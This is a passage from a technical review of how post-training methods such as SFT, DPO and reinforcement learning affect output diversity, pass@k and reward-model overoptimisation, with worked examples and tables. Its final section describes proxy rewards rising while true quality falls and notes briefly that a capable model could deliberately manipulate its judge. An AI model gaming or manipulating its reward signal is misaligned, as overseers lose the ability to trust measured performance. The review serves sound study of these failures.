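The HumanEval figure may be too low, because SBERT vectors represent the meaning of ordinary language better than the structure of a program. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs and found that the Think model's were more alike. However, they quote a score of 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

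On GSM8K, about 8.5 of every 16 answers from the base model were correct, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. The tuned models got about 15 of every 16 right, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. This comparison probably understates the narrowing, because a larger set of equally varied answers gets a higher Vendi score. But the base model's correct answers were already fairly similar, so there may not have been much variety to lose on school mathematics problems with one standard method.

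This split can't be calculated for stories or contested questions, because they have no list of correct answers. Both tuned lines lost 63 percent of the base model's variety on stories, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, the Think model lost 78 percent. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures detect when text becomes less varied, but not which viewpoints have disappeared.

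### Data or method?

The recovery in the Instruct line is the best evidence in this study that data matter. SFT trains a model to match its examples, so examples from two related models teach a narrow range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a compatible result for survey answers and computer programs. Some models started less varied than the target data and others more varied, and SFT moved both towards the target. The paper concludes that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse.

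Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary the number of teachers alone, though. The Instruct data also differ in format and subject, and retraining a narrowed model may itself make its answers more varied. They are right to say that the stage at which variety is lost varies with the data, but elsewhere they go further and say that the data determine it.

The researchers ruled out the possibility that writing out reasoning forces a model towards one answer. When they made the Think models skip the reasoning, accuracy on algebra problems fell by 28 percentage points, but the answers were no more varied, with stories a small exception. From this they conclude that changes made when using a model can't restore the lost variety, but they tested only one such change, switching off reasoning. They also used the same temperature for every model, whereas the base model's recommended setting is 1.0, so the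 gap in variety may be larger in ordinary use.

RL-Zero's 93 percent should also be read with caution, since the models may have kept their variety partly because reinforcement learning changed their answers so little on these tests. On GSM8K, they answered between 50 and 61 percent of problems correctly, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

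None of the Olmo 3 lines used reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so the RL column doesn't measure what classic RLHF would do. None used a KL penalty in reinforcement learning either. Karouzos and colleagues recommend leaving the penalty out to recover variety, but they had no penalised model for comparison. In *SuperHF* (2023), a strong penalty kept the similarity between completions close to the base model's but slightly lowered the reward. Larger models could also behave differently from the 7-billion-parameter versions. Comparing only final answers doesn't show whether the reasoning became less varied.

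### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, on open-ended requests, each model repeats itself and different models give very similar answers. Users may therefore get the same idea even if they switch to another company's model. The paper's dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,000 real requests and more than 31,000 human preference annotations, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

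Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute some of the original paper's main evidence. That paper's best-known example is that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues did not find this pattern when they analysed the answers in several ways, including by what each one compared time to. They also object to the baseline, which compares answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, however creative their authors are. A stricter baseline removed much of the effect but not all of it, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

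Finished models could resemble each other because they learned from similar web pages, from each other's answers or from judges with similar tastes, so their similarity wouldn't show which stage reduced variety. Comparisons with base models are more informative. Karouzos and colleagues report that West and Potts found in 2025 that base models produced more varied output than aligned ones.

The difference matters to researchers who want to use language models in place of human subjects. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a study that simulated groups of individuals with ten open models by varying the prompts and temperatures. It then compared their word-colour associations and similarity judgements with those of real people. Tuning with human or AI feedback reduced the models' conceptual diversity.

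### Default answers and steering

A narrow default may be harmless if the user can change it. A model that suggests a meat dish when it knows nothing about the user should suggest a vegan one after learning that the user is vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training narrows only the default, which they call default collapse, or also reduces the model's ability to adapt, which they call steerability loss.

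The researchers used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions express opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each value. They then asked the copies new questions, with or without an instruction to follow a particular value. All training questions were multiple-choice, and the tests included topics left out of training.

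With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. They also lost the ability to choose the other side when instructed, but more slowly. DPO and RLHF had both effects too, and a weaker KL penalty made the models worse at following that instruction after the same number of steps. In the RLHF runs, the program calculated the average reward exactly over the two options instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise can't explain the collapse there. One-sided preferences were enough to cause the collapse with all three methods.

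When Dierking and colleagues asked which action expressed the opposing value, the models had mostly lost the ability to tell, so the failure usually wasn't refusal. Some could still argue for that value in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, but further training weakened this ability too. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama models only to identify which answer matched which value. Both recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, while the models' default choices stayed mostly the same. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

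These experiments trained models towards one side of a single value, which developers of general chatbots wouldn't normally do. They show that standard methods can damage steering, but not how much they have damaged it in current chatbots. Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the training objective to specify how often each perspective should appear. In two early tests, this change brought the mix of views on one value closer to a chosen target while the model learned to favour one side of another value.

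### A preference for familiar text

Human judges could also make models' answers less varied without meaning to. According to the typicality-bias hypothesis, people tend to prefer familiar text over equally good alternatives. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2025) for this bias in preference data, and predicts from it that models' answers will be less varied after DPO than after SFT.

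The tilted distribution shows why even a small bias could matter. Suppose the reward model adds α log π₀(y) to an answer's quality, q(y), so that text the reference model finds more probable gets a higher reward. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

Suppose one of two equally good answers starts out three times as likely as the other. With α = β, the exponent is 2, and that answer ends up nine times as likely. If β is a fifth of α, the exponent is 6, and it ends up 729 times as likely. A weaker penalty therefore amplifies the initial bias more, even between equally good answers.

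ChatGPT's early habits fit this account. When researchers asked it for jokes 1,008 times in 2023, over 90 percent of its replies were one of the same 25 jokes. OpenAI's models also kept writing rhymed four-line stanzas when asked to imitate Walt Whitman, who is known for unrhymed verse. Even with 17 of his poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results avoided rhymed four-line stanzas. One commenter on janus's post suggested that raters without much interest in poetry find rhyme easier to judge and so reward it. But narrow SFT data, or the general sharpening that comes from maximising any reward, could also explain these habits.

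The loss of variety from DPO in Olmo 3 also doesn't show whether a preference for familiar text is the cause. The preference pairs relied largely on other models rather than human raters. Those models might have picked up a preference for familiar text from people, but DPO could also narrow the answers without any such preference.

### Restoring variety through data and prompts

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the lost variety to the range of subjects in SFT examples. They asked base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and genre, and the researchers used the entropy of these labels to measure variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models generally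 wrote less varied ones. The released tuned models had also had training other than SFT, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. In separate SFT experiments, however, models that fitted the examples more closely also wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates what a story is about from how well the model writes it. During pretraining, short descriptions of topic, setting and other features precede the documents, so the model learns to generate the descriptions too. During SFT, developers include a description with each example but calculate the loss only on the answer. When answering a new prompt, the model first generates a description and then writes an answer to match. Suppose the pretraining data set stories in villages, cities, ships and space stations equally often, while 90 percent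 of the SFT stories take place in villages and the rest are split evenly among the other three settings. Ordinary SFT would lower the entropy of the setting from 1.39 to 0.43 nats. With annotation-anchored training, the model would learn to write a good village story without learning to choose villages 90 percent of the time.

For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the annotation method closed about 85 percent of the gap in story variety between the base model and ordinary SFT. Annotated models also gave more varied answers on three other sets of open-ended prompts. But the method changes pretraining, so developers can't simply apply it to a finished model.

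Replacing model-written examples with human ones is simpler but less reliable. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that SFT and DPO on human-written material generally increased the variety of teaching approaches only to a limited extent. Feedback on essays was an exception, but even there the model used a smaller, more repetitive vocabulary within each type of comment. It also exaggerated the human teachers' habit of asking questions, which appeared in 41.5 percent of its comments and 27 percent of theirs.

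Prompts can recover some variety without any training. janus got a much more even spread of random numbers from text-davinci-002 by imitating a Python session in the prompt, which suggests that the model still had this ability but the usual question format had hidden it. In verbalised sampling, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program can then pick one at random. This may help because a list that repeats one joke five times is a poor response, even if that joke scores best on its own.

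Springer and colleagues tested a related prompt that asked for several different stories in one reply, without probabilities. Variety rose but stayed well below the base model's. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably raised measured variety, and they reject the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that only changes to training can help. When a prompt does ask for probabilities and a program samples by them, variety also depends on the numbers the model gives. If the model gives its usual joke a probability of 0.9, users will still see that joke nine times out of ten.

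## Does selection teach new abilities or make existing ones more frequent?

Reinforcement learning raises the share of problems that a model solves on the first attempt. The gain could come from new abilities, or from producing more often the solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. Most of the evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem, where a loss of variety in their answers lowers performance the most.

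### Pass@k and crossing curves

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers solves a problem. For a problem that a model solves with probability s, it is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Researchers average this over the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves them 10 percent and 2 percent of the time, and a tuned model solves them 90 percent and 0 percent of the time:

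| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | Over 99% | 50% |

The tuned model does much better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. This happens because training made one problem easy and the other impossible.

Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain a correct answer:

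pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With two correct answers among eight samples, the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 percent.

### The case for reweighting

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained directly from the base model. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, with 128 attempts at each, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more than its trained version.

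They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

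Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points. The narrowing therefore came mostly while the model was overfitting to its training problems. In Yue and colleagues' own results at step 150, three of the six algorithms they tried did slightly better than the base model on new problems at k = 256, and all six did on MATH500, although they write that base models consistently win at large k.

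The trained models solved few problems that their starting models couldn't. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high average probability to the trained model's answers, and concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model. This evidence is weaker, because it covers only two problems and averages over all tokens. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4 percent. The perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never produce the solution.

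By contrast, a Qwen model given supervised training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues infer that a teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR only makes the model use its old ones more efficiently. Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing under RLVR. When they raised the RLVR-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

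In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so that they knew exactly what the models had been trained on. The data included three collections of worked problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language.

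When Zhao and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with PPO on GSM8K problems, the model switched almost entirely to answering in the TinyGSM format within one pass through the data. Accuracy rose most during that same pass, and pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. With a stronger KL penalty, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, pass@64 stayed stable, and pass@1 was similar.

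Reinforcement learning didn't always favor the most common or the most accurate format. One base model wrote 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in TinyGSM, but shifted to TinyGSM during reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model shifted to that format instead, even though its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate. Its final accuracy was lower. The larger models mostly shifted to ordinary language.

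But a change of format explains only part of the gain. Accuracy also rose in a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, and training on GSM8K improved results on harder problems from MATH and AIME.

### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, sampling differently from the base model should produce the same gain. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which draws each answer y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α was 4.

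Lowering the temperature isn't equivalent to power sampling, because it sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose one answer begins with "First" and has a probability of 0.40, while two others begin with "Second" and have probabilities of 0.30 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the program usually picks "Second", because the two answers that begin with it have a combined probability of 0.60. It gives the most probable answer only 16 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for power sampling.

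Calculating p(y)^α for every possible answer is impossible, so the program starts with a draft and repeatedly regenerates it from a random point. It accepts or rejects each new version based on the probabilities of the new and current versions. On MATH500, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a later method that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

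For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du report these accuracies on mathematics, programming and science questions:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, sampling at a low temperature gave two thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling gave 87 percent of it without lowering pass@k as GRPO did. The comparison was less fair with Phi-3.5-mini, because a poor GRPO training run lowered the model's HumanEval score from 21 to 13 percent. That partly explains power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval.

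Harder problems gave a different result. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, so the 71.1 percent already included some sharpening. On AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain. It also worked poorly on long solutions, and the share of AIME answers without a final result rose from 12 to 22 percent.

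Power sampling can help only where the base model's most probable answers are usually right, because it can't favour a rare correct answer as a reward can. In the four-answer example, A has a base probability of 0.50 and a reward of 0. With α = 4, power sampling would return A 88 percent of the time and D, the best answer, about once in 11,000 samples.

### Problems without a correct sample

RLVR also has difficulty with rare correct answers, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that problems just beyond a model's current ability are the most likely to be wasted this way. At a success rate of one in a million, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 samples would contain a correct answer.

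This argument treats each problem separately, but training on one problem changes the weights the model uses for all of them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right with a probability of 0.1, so its chance of solving the whole problem is one in ten billion. Best-of-n can multiply that chance by at most n, so even a million samples would raise it only to about one in 10,000. But the base model produces plenty of correct answers to one-step problems. If training on them raises the chance of a correct step to 0.9, and the model applies the improvement to longer problems, it will solve the ten-step problem about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), even if the base model never produced a correct solution to it.

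Partial credit can have a similar effect on a single problem. For example, ten ideal rounds of fine-tuning on the best of four samples have the same effect as one selection from 1,048,576 samples, because each round starts from the better answers of the round before. When all the early samples fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same score, so there are no better answers for the next round to start from.

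### Composing skills

The ten-step calculation assumes that a model can join steps it has learned separately. Researchers have tested this with invented string functions, such as reversing a word or shifting each letter forward. Applying these two in order turns "abc" into "cba" and then "dcb". Because the functions are invented, experimenters can control which combinations the model has practised.

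In 2025, Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine functions it already knew. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same kind of task and found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy on new combinations of various lengths.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this with chains of arithmetic problems. When the SFT examples included two-part chains, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts. When the SFT examples included no chains, it did not improve accuracy, even though the model could solve the parts. The paper says this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

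Another string experiment shows how much the starting point matters. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compared direct reinforcement learning with a version that began with supervised examples of chains. The approximate accuracies on new chains of four functions were:

| Training | All 21 functions | The 11 functions that keep the string's length |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | Under 3% | Under 3% |
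| Supervised examples only | 40% | 48% |
| Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | 50% | 61% |

Direct reinforcement learning failed even with twice the token budget, as we would expect if the model rarely sampled a correct chain. The supervised stage produced most of the ability, and reinforcement learning added 10 to 13 percentage points.

Practising the parts alone also wasn't enough in more realistic tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained some models on single operations on data structures and others on tasks that combine those operations, and concluded that models need the combined tasks to learn how the operations interact. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that accuracy on separately trained skills often passed 69 percent, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two of those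 skills. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

### Longer training and a curriculum

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. Their 450-step run used 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem, or about 460,000 answers. Reflection AI's run for Beam sampled more than 200 times as many. But longer training on the same 2,000 problems lowered pass@256, so any benefit from longer runs probably also requires more varied problems.

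ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, is the best-known attempt to teach a model new abilities through reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related NVIDIA report, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The developers used a small KL penalty and, when progress stalled, replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one.

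These resets gradually relax the penalty. If each run reached its tilted distribution, m runs with a reset after each would produce a distribution proportional to π₀(y) · exp(m·r(y)/β), the same as one run with β divided by m. The penalty was already tiny (β = 0.0001), so the resets probably helped the training process more than they changed its target.

The NVIDIA report gives average pass@1 gains of 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in code and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. These gains could come from new abilities or from more frequent use of existing ones. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so it may have acquired new methods that way before reinforcement learning began.

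Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum to raise pass@256. In each of three rounds, they draw 256 answers per problem to find which problems the current model solves often, rarely or never. They then fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it rarely solves and ten that are slightly too hard for it. Finally, they apply GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the trained models solved 226. They also failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded, which left 350 unsolved.

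Some details make the size of the gain uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training and 42 after, but the reported counts are 86 and 38. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, which suggests that something in the test, such as a length limit, lowered its score. Training also used the teacher's solutions, so the gain isn't due to reinforcement learning alone. The experiment fits the view that selection can build on a new method once some other source has made the model likely enough to sample it.

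### Lucky guesses, flawed reasoning and leaked problems

Large values of k can make the base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with success rates below 5 percent. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems the model could guess without reasoning, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

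Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the crossing curves, although there are few AIME problems and it isn't always clear whether a solution's reasoning should count as correct. One base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct calculates how many residents of a town own four items. It gives one total as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905, but the errors cancel and the final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the solution. Cai and colleagues cite other work that scored the reasoning as well as the answer, and whose conclusions about RLVR were more favourable.

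Leaked test problems could distort the comparison too. If a problem was in a base model's pretraining data, one of the model's many samples might reproduce the memorized answer, and reinforcement learning could raise pass@1 just by making that answer more frequent. Most of these studies use Qwen models, and Zhao and colleagues note that Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code used in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their reinforcement learning data, but the problems could still have been in the data used for earlier training.

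Leaked test problems can't easily explain all of these results. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, which are less likely to be in the pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues also saw pass@64 fall in models they had pretrained themselves.

### Rare answers and practical value

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no correct answer is strictly impossible before training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a solution, and they use values of k, the number of answers sampled per problem, that are practical to run. Whether a problem counts as within a model's ability therefore depends on how often the model solves it. At k = 256, a model that succeeds on 0.27 percent of its attempts has an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

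A model that solves a problem in one of every million attempts, on average, needs about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If training raised that rate to 50 percent, it would have made an existing answer more frequent. But for the model's users, a practically unsolvable problem would have become one the model solves half the time.

High pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer. A proof checker or a set of tests can do this. Without one, users might take the most common of several answers. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's most common answer out of 16 was right for 17 percent of AIME problems, and the trained model's was right for 26 percent.

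Zhang and colleagues also found that the trained model's pass@k can understate the value of what it learned. On 120 AIME problems with 256 attempts each, the base model solved 61.6 percent and the trained model 61.4 percent. A hybrid that sampled from the base model, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed (about 4 percent of positions), solved 67.5 percent. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer gave the same pass@1 as the hybrid but solved only 61.5 percent.

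The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A version with 8 billion parameters gave similar results, with 68.3 percent for the base model, 66.8 for the trained model and 72.5 for the hybrid. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never reach. Their results suggest that it taught useful choices but also reduced variety, which hid some of the benefit. These models are small, and even the largest in the pass@k comparisons, with 32 billion parameters, is much smaller than leading systems.

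### Training for pass@k

Developers can also use pass@k as the training objective. For one prompt, its gradient is:

∇ pass@k = k (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇s

With k = 8, a problem with a 1 percent success rate gets 7.5 times the weight it would have in ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with a 50 percent success rate gets 0.06 times. Training therefore nearly stops on problems the model already solves reliably. MaxRL has the same effect to a lesser extent.

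This objective also favours variety when the model can't tell which answer is right. In the "a cup of" example, where the verifier accepts only the word in the chosen passage, a policy that always answers "tea" succeeds 70 percent of the time, even with a second attempt at the same passage. A policy that samples "tea" with a probability of 0.7 succeeds 79 percent of the time in two attempts, and no other probability does better. With two possible answers, training for pass@2 therefore favours the true frequencies, as pretraining does. With k = 8, the best probability for "tea" is 0.53, close to an even split.

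Training for pass@k lowers the success rate on the first attempt, and it still depends on finding a correct sample. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts and k = 8, the problem gets almost eight times its usual weight, but nearly every group of samples contains only failures and produces no update.

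## What happens when the judge is an imperfect measure of what is wanted?

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it is only a proxy for what developers want. Selection can keep raising the proxy reward after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

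### When the errors are only noise

An imperfect judge doesn't have to make answers worse. Suppose an answer's true quality, X, and the judge's error, Z, are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is X + Z. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true quality of answers with a proxy reward of c:

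E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

With equal variances this is c/2, so half of the apparent gain is noise. When the judge picks the best of 16 answers, its pick has an average proxy reward of 2.50 and an average true quality of 1.25, while a perfect judge's pick would average a true quality of 1.77. With 1,000 answers, the average proxy reward rises to 4.58 and the average true quality to 2.29.

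For best-of-n, this result depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on their independence. Suppose the judge also mistakenly adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. The chosen answer's true quality then rises to about 1.6 at 100 samples but falls to 0.6 at 3,000, where the winner is nearly always one of a few answers that received the extra points. At 10,000 samples it recovers to 1.1, because the program can now choose from about ten such answers.

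Training with a KL penalty targets the tilted distribution, which weights each answer by exp((X + Z)/β), where X is true quality and Z is the judge's error. This factor is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(Z/β), so errors that are independent of quality leave X with the same distribution it would have without them. They only add to the KL divergence. True quality can therefore fall at this target only if the errors are related to it.

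*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the other extreme, a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. However large that error is, the ranking doesn't change, so best-of-n does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

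Gao and colleagues think that falls in quality in practice come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Selection makes this worse because it favours the answers with the most inflated scores. A reward model can also reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Adding that feature then raises the score without improving the answer. A capable enough model could also deliberately manipulate its judge. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

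### The founding experiment

Measuring overoptimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

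Gold reward typically rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the curves well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β isn't the coefficient of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, so the part of the curve beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction.

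The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. Substituting this into the formula gives a peak of α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. By the standard formula for best-of-n, that takes about 1,400 samples:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
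| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10,000,000 | 15.12 | 3.89 | 0.86 |

The peak is very flat. In this example, 100 samples give 94 percent of the maximum gain, and at 60,000 samples the gain has fallen only 7 percent below the maximum. A developer who uses best-of-n with a few dozen samples is unlikely to see the gain fall.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, the peak gain is 1.79 at a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated less well or needed an extra constant.

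Results for single prompts are much less orderly than these averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small, 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times that of "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

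Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, whereas making four passes over the same ones did not. A larger language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

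### Why KL divergence is a poor warning sign

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. Best-of-n stays near the starting model, and its divergence grows only with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the result of the previous step, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

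Adding a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, but it didn't raise the gold reward reached at any given divergence. The penalised runs had higher proxy rewards at the same divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold was larger. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

A small measured divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The logged KL divergence was only 0.007 nats at step 45. Training programs often log an average per token, and if this one did, the divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats. The estimate of the early decline is imprecise because it rests on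 so few questions, but by the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 had fallen by 43 percentage points.

### How much optimisation the data can support

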